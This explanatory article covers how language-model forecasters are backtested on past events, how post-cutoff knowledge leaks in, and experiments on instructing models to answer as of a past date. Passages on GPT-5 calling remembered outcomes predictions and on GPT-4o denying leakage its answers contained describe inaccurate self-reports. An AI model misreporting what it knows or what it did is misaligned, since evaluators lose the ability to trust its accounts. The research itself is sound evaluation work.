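# Can Language Models Reason as if They Did Not Know What Came Later?

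## Why a model's foresight is tested on the past, and what can go wrong

Researchers use "forecasting" to mean putting a probability on an event before anyone knows how it will turn out. People do this in tournaments and on prediction markets, and since the early 2020s researchers have set the same task for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these tests use events that are already over. A researcher picks a past date, asks the model for a forecast as of that date, and scores the answer against what then happened. This is called a backtest, a term from finance, where traders test strategies on old prices. A backtest is valid only if nothing learned after the chosen date improves the forecast. This is hard to ensure because language models learn from enormous collections of text, which probably cover much of what happened after that date.

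### How a forecasting question works

A forecasting question needs wording precise enough that people who disagree about other things will still agree on the answer. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, tell authors to define their terms, name an authoritative source and think through the edge cases. Authors should also apply the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", which a question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails the test, while "Will the US lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050?" does much better. Each question has an open date, a close date after which nobody can change a forecast, and a date by which the author expects the answer to be known. Settling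 the answer is called resolution, and only the site's administrators can do it, which keeps authors from reinterpreting their own questions afterwards.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) poses 287 questions as of July 1, 2026. One is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 will exceed 0.6%, the figure first published for the first quarter. The question resolved on August 13, when the Office for National Statistics released the estimate. The quarter had ended by July 1, but the estimate was not yet public. A forecaster working on that date may use anything published by then but nothing published later.

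The forecaster answers with a probability *p*. The usual way to grade it is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Researchers average these scores over many questions. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 on every question, so 0.25 is the average to beat.

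Exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score under this rule. If someone believes that an event has a 70% chance, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as reporting 0.5. The best model that Wang and colleagues tested, with news and web pages to read, removed about 31% of the squared error of a constant 0.5, which puts its average near 0.17. The gap between an uninformed forecaster and a very good one is therefore fairly small, and a little illicit knowledge is enough to close it.

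### Why researchers don't simply wait

The cleanest test uses questions that are still open and scores the model's answers when the events resolve. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard, but explains that researchers often avoid it because the wait can last months or years, which is too long for anyone who wants to compare this week's model with last week's. Wang and colleagues also point out that models tested live at different times answer different questions, so their scores are not comparable.

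A backtest gives a score immediately, and any number of models can answer the same questions. If the questions come from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, the researcher also gets a human benchmark, because the market price on the past date is a crowd forecast based on the public information of the time. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) use this benchmark and say that a backtest should measure the probability the model *would* have given on the past date, before anybody knew the outcome. Only that forecast could have been useful, since a trader or analyst could have acted on it.

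### Three dates on one line

Whether a backtest can recover that probability depends on the order of three dates. The *forecast date* is the past date from which the model is supposed to answer, which is July 1, 2026 in the growth example. The *resolution* date in that example is August 13. The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data is said to contain nothing. It depends on the model, so it can fall before, between or after the other two dates. The table shows the order of the dates for three imaginary models given the growth question.

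| Training data ends | Place on the timeline | What training could have supplied |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Before the forecast date | Nothing from after July 1 |
| Late July 2026 | Between forecast date and resolution | Some weeks of later news, but no growth figure |
| October 2026 | After resolution | The figure, and whatever people wrote about it |

The model from May has *true ignorance* of the outcome because its training data ends before the outcome existed. The model from October can at most manage *simulated ignorance*, which a researcher asks for with an instruction such as "ignore everything you learned after July 1". The July model is truly ignorant of the outcome, but its training data may include business surveys and retail figures that no forecaster had on July 1. Wang and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the forecast date to fall after the training cutoff of every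 model in the test. Checking only that the question resolves after the cutoff does not exclude it.

True ignorance is plainly better than simulated ignorance, but it leaves few usable questions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* that the most capable models tend to have the latest cutoffs and so the fewest usable questions, and that a comparison of several models can use only events that postdate all of their cutoffs. Every new release also rules out some questions that were usable for its predecessor. If simulated ignorance worked, researchers could use the whole archive of resolved questions. For example, they could ask a current model about the 2024 US presidential election and instruct it to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. However, the paper reports that this approach fails.

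### Three ways for later knowledge to get in

*Leakage* is any way that information from after the forecast date improves a backtested forecast. Researchers in finance and economics call the resulting error look-ahead bias.

Later information most obviously reaches a model through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that store everything the model has learned. Ye and colleagues illustrate this with the 2022 football World Cup. A current model asked who will win it answers Argentina with near-certainty, because its training data contains reports written after the final. Its score on that question would be almost perfect but would measure only memory.

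The weights can contribute more than outright recall of this kind. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, distinguish *answer leakage*, where the model has memorized the outcome, from *evidence leakage*, where it has absorbed later text that merely correlates with the outcome. Suppose a question posed in early 2023 asks whether a country will enter a recession by the end of that year. A model may have no memory of the official verdict but still have read many reports from that autumn about layoffs and closed shops, or about crowded restaurants. Those reports shift its forecast in the right direction, even though a researcher may find no later fact in its explanation. Small shifts matter because the Brier score squares the error, as Zhang and Stadie work out formally. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 on an event that happens improves the score from 0.25 to 0.09. Evidence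 leakage is also much harder to catch, because a confident, specific answer looks suspicious, while 0.7 looks like good judgment and sometimes is. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, caution that having later facts in the weights is a precondition for leakage, but is a fault only when those facts influence an answer that should rest on earlier knowledge alone.

Later information can also reach a model through the documents it reads. Many forecasting systems search the web before they answer, and in a backtest the researcher restricts the search to pages from before the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues found such restrictions unreliable. Publishers update pages without changing the date at the top, and an old article can carry a sidebar of current headlines. Even if a page has not changed, its high ranking can reveal that its subject later became important. A search for "wuhan",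 limited to dates before December 2018, prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. The text of those pages could be authentic for its date, but the ranking would still reflect events in 2020.

The choice of questions can reveal answers even if the model has not been trained on later information and cannot look anything up. Paleka and colleagues imagine that someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher includes this question in a 2025 backtest because it has resolved, the answer must be "no", since she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model that works out when the test is taking place can deduce this without knowing anything about the Queen's health. They compare this to meeting a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The traveller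 could hardly grade the answer unless alien life had been found by 2035.

### What outcome knowledge does to people

Psychologists encountered the problem of simulated ignorance long before language models existed. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called *hindsight bias*. The founding experiments date from 1975 and are described in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper. Israeli students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurka victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

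Fischhoff randomly assigned each student to one of five groups. The "Before" group read only the passage. Each of the four "After" groups read an extra sentence that presented one of the four endings as true, so three of these groups received a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage. In one run, the Before group gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, while students who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. The false report of a Gurka victory also raised the average estimate for that ending, from 21.3% to 38.4%. In all 24 such comparisons, across four events and six runs, the group that had read an ending rated it more probable than the Before group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

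In a follow-up closer to what backtesters do, Fischhoff gave 80 other students the passages with endings and told them to "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than the Before groups did, which was not significantly different from the earlier 10.8 points. The effect varied between events. For the Gurka war it almost vanished (29.8% for a British victory, against 29.4% without the ending), while for a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 the estimate for the actual outcome more than doubled, from 11.3% to 24.6%. Another 94 students had to guess how other students had answered, and those who knew an ending overestimated by 8.7 points how likely uninformed students had thought it was.

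FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists one successful replication of this finding and two failures. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and repeated the experiment with the instruction to disregard the ending; it found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, are a reason not to rely on the exact figures. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that the bias has been found in many other settings, from clinical diagnosis to patent evaluation. It concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might.

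### How far the comparison with models goes

The shared difficulty is that telling a model to disregard information does not restore the judgment it would have made without that information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, showed this outside forecasting. They gave two older models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's race and gender. Asking the models to answer as if they did not know these details moved their answers further from the ones they gave when the details were absent. For GPT-4.1, the average gap grew from 3.85 to 9.24 on a log-odds scale.

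But models do not reliably err in the same direction as people. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, ran a test much like Fischhoff's on current models, using short everyday situations with two possible outcomes. The prompt disclosed one outcome and asked for a prediction based on the situation alone. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the disclosed outcome a slightly lower probability than they did without disclosure, whereas people would have given it a higher one. Jhang does not identify a cause. The models could be overcorrecting, or these publicly available items may have been in their training data.

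This result does not show that models can set aside later knowledge in a backtest. In Jhang's test, one sentence of the prompt states the outcome, and a model can identify that sentence and discount it. What a model learned in training about the year after a forecast date is spread through its weights, mixed with everything else it uses to reason, and there may be no particular sentence to discount. Fischhoff's false endings swayed people about as readily as true ones, so hindsight could make their judgments less accurate. But in a backtest the later knowledge is mostly true, so failing to set it aside improves a model's score.

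Unlike a person, a model can consult a copy of itself that has not seen certain details in its prompt. Christian and Mazor let their models send a question, with the biasing details removed, to a fresh copy of themselves, so those details could not affect the copy's answer. In a backtest, this would deal with a stray headline in a retrieved document, since the researcher can leave the document out and ask again. It would not remove what the model learned in training, because the fresh copy has the same weights and was trained on the same text about Argentina.

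## What changes when a model is told to answer from a past date

The easiest way to try to keep a model from using later knowledge is to tell it to ignore that knowledge. Researchers can do this with any model, including those they can access only through a company's servers. The instruction can change the model's answers without changing its weights, and experiments since 2025 show that it changes some kinds of answers much more than others.

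### Facts in the question and facts behind it

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote two prompts of this kind. One tells the model that its memory ends on December 31 of a given year and that it must ignore later developments, "even if they seem obvious or intuitive to you now". The other is similar but lets the model think step by step before it answers, without showing its reasoning. They tested both on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, using three sets of questions whose correct answers depend on the date.

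| Question set | Number of questions | Example | Answer today | Answer that fits the past date | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct facts | 675 | Is TikTok accessible in India? (memory ends in 2019) | No | Yes | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (around 2010) | A video platform | The ticking of a clock | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | 689 | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics? (2018) | 2021 | 2020 | 19.2% |

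For the direct facts and the consequences, the model chose between today's answer and the older one, and Gao and colleagues counted a success when the instruction made it switch to the older one. For word meanings, the model wrote a definition, and they counted a success when the instruction moved the definition closer to the older sense. Even a small shift counted, so the 70% figure is generous.

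When a question names the later fact, the model can check that fact against the date. India banned TikTok in 2020, so a model told to answer from 2019 can rule out the ban by its date. The Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic, and its answer, 2021, doesn't look forbidden because people in 2018 could talk about 2021. To reject that answer, the model has to identify why the Games took place that year, recognize that the reason arose after 2018, and work out what people expected before then. Results from models trained to reason at length before answering fit this explanation. On the consequence questions, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 70% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 50%, compared with 12% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. On direct facts, where one check is enough, the reasoning models had only a small lead.

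Gao and colleagues suggest two further causes. Much of the training text is undated, and the models had probably never been trained to follow an instruction to answer from a past date.

Forecasting questions are most like the third set. The question about a recession in 2023 doesn't mention that autumn's layoffs, so a model that has read about them has to recognize by itself that it should ignore them. Current flagship models reason before answering, so the older 19% probably understates how well they can do this, though o3 still gave today's answer about half the time.

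### Making the model write something first

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to strengthen the instruction by having the model write a sentence before its answer. With the "Self-Recall" prompt, the model briefly states the cutoff it is working under. With "Question-Recall", it summarises in one sentence the facts relevant to the question, with their years, which is meant to steer it towards facts valid before the cutoff. The researchers reused the three question sets but gave the consequence questions four options. From the direct-fact and consequence sets, they kept only the questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. For the consequence questions, the table shows how often each model chose the answer that fitted the past date.

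| Model | Instruction alone | With "let's think step by step" | With the cutoff restated | With the cutoff restated, then dated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 70.2% |

The figures for GPT-4o are much higher than Gao and colleagues found, presumably because of the different options and the filtering. Only comparisons within a row are safe. In those comparisons, restating the cutoff helped every model by 7 to 14 percentage points, and the dated facts added a little more. The gains were smaller and less consistent on direct facts and word meanings.

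Step-by-step thinking halved GPT-4o's success, which is surprising because the reasoning models did well in the earlier experiment. Asai and colleagues suspect that writing out the steps brings up later facts, which the model then follows. In one example, the model was supposed to know nothing after 2004 and was asked when YouTube's Partner Program launched. Thinking step by step, it wrote that YouTube was founded in 2005 and the program followed in 2007, and it chose 2007. After a one-sentence statement of its cutoff, it chose "never launched", the expected answer. Models trained to reason may be better at catching such a mistake partway through. The step-by-step prompt barely lowered the success of gpt-oss-120b, the only such model in this experiment, but one model is weak evidence.

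Even the best prompts failed on roughly a third of the consequence questions. When a model was asked to define "flash mob" with a memory ending in 2002, its answer began with a disclaimer that its knowledge was limited to information from before 2003, then gave the modern definition, including social media. With the Question-Recall prompt, its answer included the detail that the term became popular after a first well-known event in 2003, which was after the cutoff.

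A correct answer can also rest on hindsight. One question was whether El Salvador had adopted Bitcoin as legal tender, to be answered as if the model's memory ended in 2020. The country's legislature did not vote for this until June 2021, so the Question-Recall response, "no", was correct. But its overview of the relevant facts mentioned that "plans were discussed". A writer in 2020 is very unlikely to have picked this out as the thing to know about El Salvador's currency. The remark did not affect the yes-or-no answer, but if the question had been how likely El Salvador was to adopt Bitcoin within a year, it would have pushed the forecast towards the truth.

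Another approach is to ask the model afterwards whether its answer used later information, and to have it revise the answer if so. Liu and colleagues tested this as one of five prompting strategies in their ExAnte benchmark. In one task, models listed notable computer science papers from the first part of a year. GPT-4o, answering as of July 1, 2018, listed the paper on the language model BERT, which appeared that October. When asked to check, it replied that there was no leakage. In 294 such checks, GPT-4o reported no leakage 161 times and reported a problem 44 times, although about 80% of its lists included a paper from after the date. The check worked better for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose share of lists with a later paper fell from 66% to 40%, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose share fell from 78% to 39%.

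### Near dates are harder than distant ones

Another ExAnte task uses 304 events, such as accidents and election results, that nobody could have dated in advance. Liu and colleagues first checked that a model could recall the date of the event. Then they told it that the current date was a year, a month or a week before the event and asked for the date again, with "I don't know" as an allowed answer. When GPT-4o was told that it was January 11, 2012, it answered that the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground on January 13, 2012. The table shows how often models gave the true date even though they were explicitly told not to use later information.

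| Model | One year before | 30 days before | 7 days before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.5% | 9.5% | 38.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.9% | 5.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.7% | 94.4% | 97.7% |

The task is artificial, because the question itself reveals that a ship will run aground and that 32 people will die. But distance also had an effect when Asai and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 900 wars, battles and other events from the 13th century onwards, asking whether an event of that name had ever occurred. With the plain instruction, the model correctly denied 75% of the events when its memory was supposed to end about a decade earlier, but only 67% when it was supposed to end just before the year of the event. The two recall prompts together raised the share to about 90% at every distance.

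Models seem to know roughly when things happened, well enough to tell 2005 from 2015 but often not June from December. The task with computer science papers requires telling months apart, because the forecast date falls in the middle of the year. GPT-4o included at least one paper from after that date in 82% of its lists. Forbidding later information did not help, and the rate with that instruction was 86%.

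This is a problem for backtests, where the forecast date and the resolution date are often close together. In the question about UK growth, they are six weeks apart.

### What a changed answer can prove

The tests described so far count a model as successful whenever it stops giving today's answer. But a model can do that by using what it learned later. In a question with two options, it can use the fact that the Tokyo Olympics took place in 2021 to infer that the examiner wants the other year.

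Liu and colleagues' results on share prices are hard to interpret for a related reason. They asked for a large technology company's share price one year ahead and included only prices that the model could recall. They counted a forecast as leaked if it came within 3% of the real price. When GPT-4o received only the past date, 87% of its forecasts leaked. Explicitly banning later information reduced this share to 7%, but the average gap between its forecasts and those of human analysts rose from 72 to 491. The model seems to have simply begun to give implausible prices.

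Stock splits may be a more innocent explanation. Amazon and Alphabet both split their shares 20 for 1 in mid-2022. A forecaster in late 2021 who knew nothing of the splits would have predicted a price in the thousands of dollars, but a year later the shares traded at around a hundred. So some of the forecasts that look worst may be the closest to real ignorance. And a forecast of 150 dollars for Amazon, made as of late 2021, reveals knowledge of the split even if it misses the real price by far more than 3%.

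Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) make a general argument from this difficulty in *The Memorization Problem*. They began by measuring how much economic history GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, had memorized. The US unemployment rates it gave for months before that cutoff were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points. Its closing levels for the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were off by an average of 0.6% over 8,488 trading days before the cutoff and 17% after it. When shown a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without a date, it named the right month and year for 90% of the days before the cutoff and 21% of those after.

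Lopez-Lira and colleagues then asked the model to state US economic growth for each quarter since 1990, using no knowledge from after 2010. In the best-known result, it put growth on the correct side of 2.5%, a line that splits the quarters roughly in half, for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of those from 2011 on. Its average error was 0.11 percentage points before the false cutoff and 0.05 after it, so it was more accurate about the years it had been told to ignore. After its real cutoff, it put growth on the correct side only 40% of the time, but a June 2025 version of the paper notes that this figure rests on just five observations, or two correct answers out of five. The much larger sample of daily share index levels is stronger evidence for the same point.

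The 98% figure also depends on where the instruction is placed. It comes from a run that gave the false cutoff only in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues also put the cutoff in the user message, which holds the question, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters after 2010. On the remaining 13 it was right 69% of the time, with an average error of 0.59 percentage points. So GPT-4o does respond to such instructions, at least when they also appear next to the question.

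Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that telling a model to answer from a past date doesn't make a backtest valid. Let *θ* be the weights of the real model, trained on all the text, and *θₜ* the weights that the same training would have produced using only text up to date *t*. A researcher wants the answer *θₜ* would give but can only observe the answer *θ* gives under the instruction. A correct answer may come from good forecasting or from recall of the outcome, while a wrong one may be a real forecasting error or the result of the model imitating someone who didn't know the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any answer from *θ* is compatible with every possible answer from *θₜ*. The same holds for models given extra training to "forget", unless someone can inspect what that training removed.

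The proof is correct but describes a worst case, in which nobody assumes anything about how the two sets of weights are related. Researchers usually have other evidence, such as the model's accuracy after its real cutoff or the answers of an older model that really doesn't know the outcome. The proof does rule out judging an instruction only by the answers it produces. GPT-4o's refusals and the 69% look like obedience, but they would look the same if the model had been pretending.

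### Separating the answer from the claim to know it

A researcher can also ask the model whether it already knows the outcome and drop the questions where it answers yes. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this safeguard with FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts are monthly values of twelve series such as inflation and mortgage rates, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The correct answer is always the figure people saw at the time. For economic data this is the first published value, and for shares it is the price unadjusted for later splits, which avoids the problem with Amazon's.

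Each fact yields four prompts, which the model receives separately. For US consumer price inflation in June 2023, they look like this:

| Prompt | What it asks | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What inflation was in June 2023 | 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2%, 2.8% |
| Recall | The same figure, from memory | Each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess |
| Predict | A prediction of the figure | Each value twice, once with "I already know the outcome" and once as a prediction of an unknown outcome |
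| Dated prediction | The same prediction, on the assumption that today is May 31, 2023 | The same eight options |

The correct value is 3.0%. The model picks a single option that contains both a figure and a claim about the model's own knowledge, so the researcher can see whether an instruction changes one without the other.

Many of these series barely move, so a model can often give the right value without remembering it, and a recall test can easily count this as memory. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the closing prices of the two preceding months, its average error on Apple's share price fell from 36% to 6%. They took this as a sign that the model had memories the question alone had failed to retrieve. But with the same help, the error was 4% for dates after the real cutoff, when the model had nothing to remember, because last month's price is a good guess for this month's.

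Qian and colleagues therefore discard every numerical fact that a forecaster could get right by choosing the option closest to the previous month's value, which removes 47% of the numerical facts. The June 2023 item stays in because inflation in May was 4.0% and the closest option, 3.4%, is wrong. For Federal Reserve rate decisions, "unchanged" is the right answer in 78% of months, so they calculate accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged rates, then average the three. A model that always picks "unchanged" then scores one third. After these controls, 1,340 facts remain, and blind guessing scores about 27%.

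GPT-5 picked the right value for 76% of these facts, but in the Recall version it chose an "I know" option for only 38% of the full set. It was right 95% of the time when it chose an "I know" option, and still right 61% of the time when it answered that it did not know. The gap was widest for share prices, where it picked the right value 59% of the time but chose an "I know" option only 5% of the time. The next table shows the results when the prediction prompt included a date.

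| Model | Claims to know, no date | Claims to know, with date | Accuracy, no date | Accuracy, with date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

Telling the models to answer from a past date nearly eliminated claims to know the outcome in three of the four models, but didn't change their accuracy. For example, when GPT-5 was told that it was the last day of 2020 and asked about Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, it chose the option that presented 55.51 dollars, the actual closing price, as a prediction of an unknown outcome. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know the outcome slightly more often when given the date, and its accuracy didn't change either.

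This result need not mean that GPT-5 was lying. It was told to answer as it would have on the earlier date, when "I do not know the outcome" would have been true. It followed that instruction for the claim but not for the number. The mismatch without a date may also be fairly harmless, since someone who vaguely remembers a share price will hesitate to say "I know it" and still recognize the right figure among four. The claims were somewhat informative, as all four models were more accurate on the facts they claimed to know, even within the same period.

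Whatever the reason, the filter doesn't work for a backtest. Qian and colleagues took the period that GPT-5 demonstrably knows about and removed every fact it claimed to know. GPT-5 still got 75% of the remaining 46% of facts right, compared with 33% in the period after its knowledge ends. A researcher who relied on this filter would have kept many remembered outcomes and scored them as forecasts. With Llama-3.3-70B, the filter left accuracy close to chance, but only by discarding 78% of the facts.

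### Where a model's knowledge ends

Because the facts are dated, FinDendro can also show when a model's knowledge runs out. Qian and colleagues take its accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 as a baseline and set a threshold halfway between that and chance:

threshold = chance + ½ × (baseline accuracy − chance)

A model's knowledge counts as ending in the last quarter when its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold. Its claims to know count as ending in the last quarter when it makes them at least half as often as it does for 2015 to 2020.

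| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims to know end | Developer's stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Third quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Third quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | None published |
| GPT-4o | First quarter of 2023 | Second quarter of 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Second quarter of 2021 | First quarter of 2023 | December 2023 |

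For GPT-5, the drop in accuracy, the drop in claimed knowledge and the stated cutoff coincide. For Llama-3.3-70B, claims of knowledge continued for seven quarters after accuracy had collapsed, and the stated cutoff is later still. Qian and colleagues infer that stated cutoffs tend to be conservative, and that measured knowledge boundaries could help researchers choose the period for a backtest, with some margin for error.

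A backtester would take a considerable risk by treating the second quarter of 2021 as the end of Llama's knowledge. The threshold is far above chance for a model with a high baseline. If the baseline is 79%, the threshold is 53%, so a model that still gets half the answers right counts as past its boundary. The boundary also depends on where the threshold is set. Setting it a third of the way up instead of halfway widens the gap between GPT-4o's knowledge and its claims from one quarter to six. Most importantly, the test measures memory for exact figures. A model may be unable to pick out the mortgage rate for December 2022 and still know who won the World Cup that month. Qian and colleagues warn that the boundary may be different for other kinds of knowledge, and that nobody should use their benchmark to certify a period as free of leakage.

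### From a remembered fact to a biased forecast

Most of these experiments ask the model for a fact and find that it knows the answer. Such knowledge is necessary for a biased forecast but doesn't prove that a forecast is biased. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) makes this distinction for financial research. It credits Lopez-Lira and colleagues with showing that models have memorized economic data, but treats whether that memory explains a given forecast's success as a separate question that needs its own statistical test.

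Whether a model can answer as if from a past date depends partly on the task. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task future-invariant if an analyst would give the same answer with or without knowledge of what came later. Copying the reported revenue out of a company's 2007 report is future-invariant. Listing the risks mentioned in the report is not, because a reader who knows about the 2008 financial crisis will find some sentences more alarming than others. Forecasts are among the tasks most affected by later knowledge, but the effect varies. Knowing the inflation rate for June 2023 answers a question about inflation that month, may help a little with one about interest rates, and is probably useless for predicting a football match.

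FinDendro's dated predictions come closest to showing a biased forecast directly, because the fact the model may remember is the same outcome it is asked to predict. But a single correct answer is weak evidence that the model remembered it. On May 31, 2023, the latest published inflation figure was 4.9%, for April. A good economist could have predicted a steep fall by June, because the exceptionally large price rise of June 2022 was about to drop out of the twelve-month comparison. A model that correctly answers 3.0% for June may have remembered the figure or worked it out in the same way.

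The evidence is GPT-5's aggregate accuracy. With a declared date, it was right about 83% of the controlled facts from the period its training data covers and 39% of those from afterwards. Some of the difference could come from the later months being harder to predict, and the simple control for persistence doesn't detect when a model extrapolates a trend. But neither seems likely to explain the 44-point gap, because GPT-5 would need the same skill at extrapolation on both sides of the boundary.

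These are choices among three or four listed values, but a forecaster normally has to give a probability. A model that reliably recognizes 55.51 dollars as Intel's closing price might raise its probability for "Intel will close above 55 dollars" to 1, raise it only slightly, or lower it if it overcorrects. Measuring that change requires probabilities from models that know the outcome and from models that don't.

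## Forecasts under simulated and true ignorance

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues collected probabilities of this kind from nine models. They used 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments between 2023 and 2025, on subjects from business and entertainment to geopolitics. For each type of prompt, they asked every model each question three times and averaged the three answers.

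### Two sets of questions, four types of prompt

The models' stated training cutoffs ranged from April 2024, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to January 2025, for DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models. Li and colleagues used these two dates to divide the questions. Every model's training data probably included the answers to the 201 questions that resolved before April 2024, but should not have included the answers to the 276 that resolved after January 2025. All nine models answered the same two sets, so none could score better merely because its cutoff gave it easier questions.

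The prompts varied in two ways. Some told the model to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, a date earlier than the resolution of any question, and some did not. Some asked for a probability straight away, and some asked the model to write out its reasoning first. With the instruction, the earlier questions test simulated ignorance and the later ones test true ignorance. Li and colleagues then compare the average Brier scores under the instruction:

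gap = average score on later questions − average score on earlier questions

A positive gap means the model did better on the questions whose answers it may have known. Li and colleagues reason that the gap would be about zero if the instruction worked.

"True ignorance" here means only ignorance of the outcome. GPT-5.1 has a stated cutoff of September 2024, so its training data cannot include the outcome of a question from spring 2025. The data does cover most of 2023 and 2024, however, and the instruction also rules out using that information. Any help from it improves scores on the later questions as well as the earlier ones, so the gap between the two doesn't measure that help.

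### How much the instruction achieved

Without the instruction, the models averaged about 0.11 on the earlier questions, the score a forecaster would get by always giving the true outcome a probability of 67%. On the later questions they averaged about 0.24, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. The instruction made the scores on the earlier questions worse, as it should, and closed 48% of the gap between the two sets, though all nine models still had one.

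The remaining gap was 0.086 Brier points for the three models that Li and colleagues class as reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six, or about 0.07 overall. If that is 52% of the original gap, the original gap was about 0.14, and the instruction raised the average Brier score on the earlier questions from 0.11 to roughly 0.18. The paper's opening diagram instead shows 0.13 on the earlier questions with the instruction and 0.26 under true ignorance, which would mean the instruction closed only 13% of the gap. The diagram may be only an illustration, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the 48% figure as approximate.

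The instruction worked much better for business questions, where it closed 91% of the distance and left a gap of 0.010, than for politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33% and left 0.111. These figures imply original distances of about 0.11 and 0.17, so the smaller starting distance for business questions doesn't fully explain their smaller remaining gap. Li and colleagues suggest that models remember heavily reported events such as elections more deeply than business figures. Heavy reporting also leaves more indirect traces. In one of their examples, a model asked to answer as of January 2023 may still take into account Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race without recalling who won.

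However, a small gap doesn't prove that the instruction worked. A model that responded to the instruction by answering 0.5 to every question would have no gap, but it wouldn't be reconstructing what it would have forecast in 2023. The 91% for business could reflect successful forgetting or vaguer answers to questions the model used to get right.

### Written reasoning and clean traces

Li and colleagues hoped that written reasoning would help models keep to the date. Without the instruction, it narrowed the gaps between the two sets of questions, because the models did worse on the earlier questions and better on the later ones. The researchers suggest that a model answering directly can retrieve a remembered outcome, and that explaining its answer interferes with this. But when the prompt contained the instruction, written reasoning had little effect, and the gaps grew slightly.

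| Models | Gap, direct answer | Gap, with written reasoning | Traces free of later facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 | 98.8% |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 | 98.2% |

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. GPT-4o checked the traces on the earlier questions for information nobody could have known before 2023, and for contradictions and errors of logic. Li and colleagues compared its judgments with those of human annotators on 36 traces and found 94% agreement on each check.

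The few traces with open violations cannot account for the gap. They made up 1.2% of the reasoning models' traces. Even if the violation had improved the Brier score by a full point in each case, the largest improvement possible, the average would have changed by only 0.012, and the gap was 0.097. So if later knowledge caused the gap, nearly all of its effect must have been on answers whose traces showed no open violation. Reading the traces and discarding those with violations would hardly change the result.

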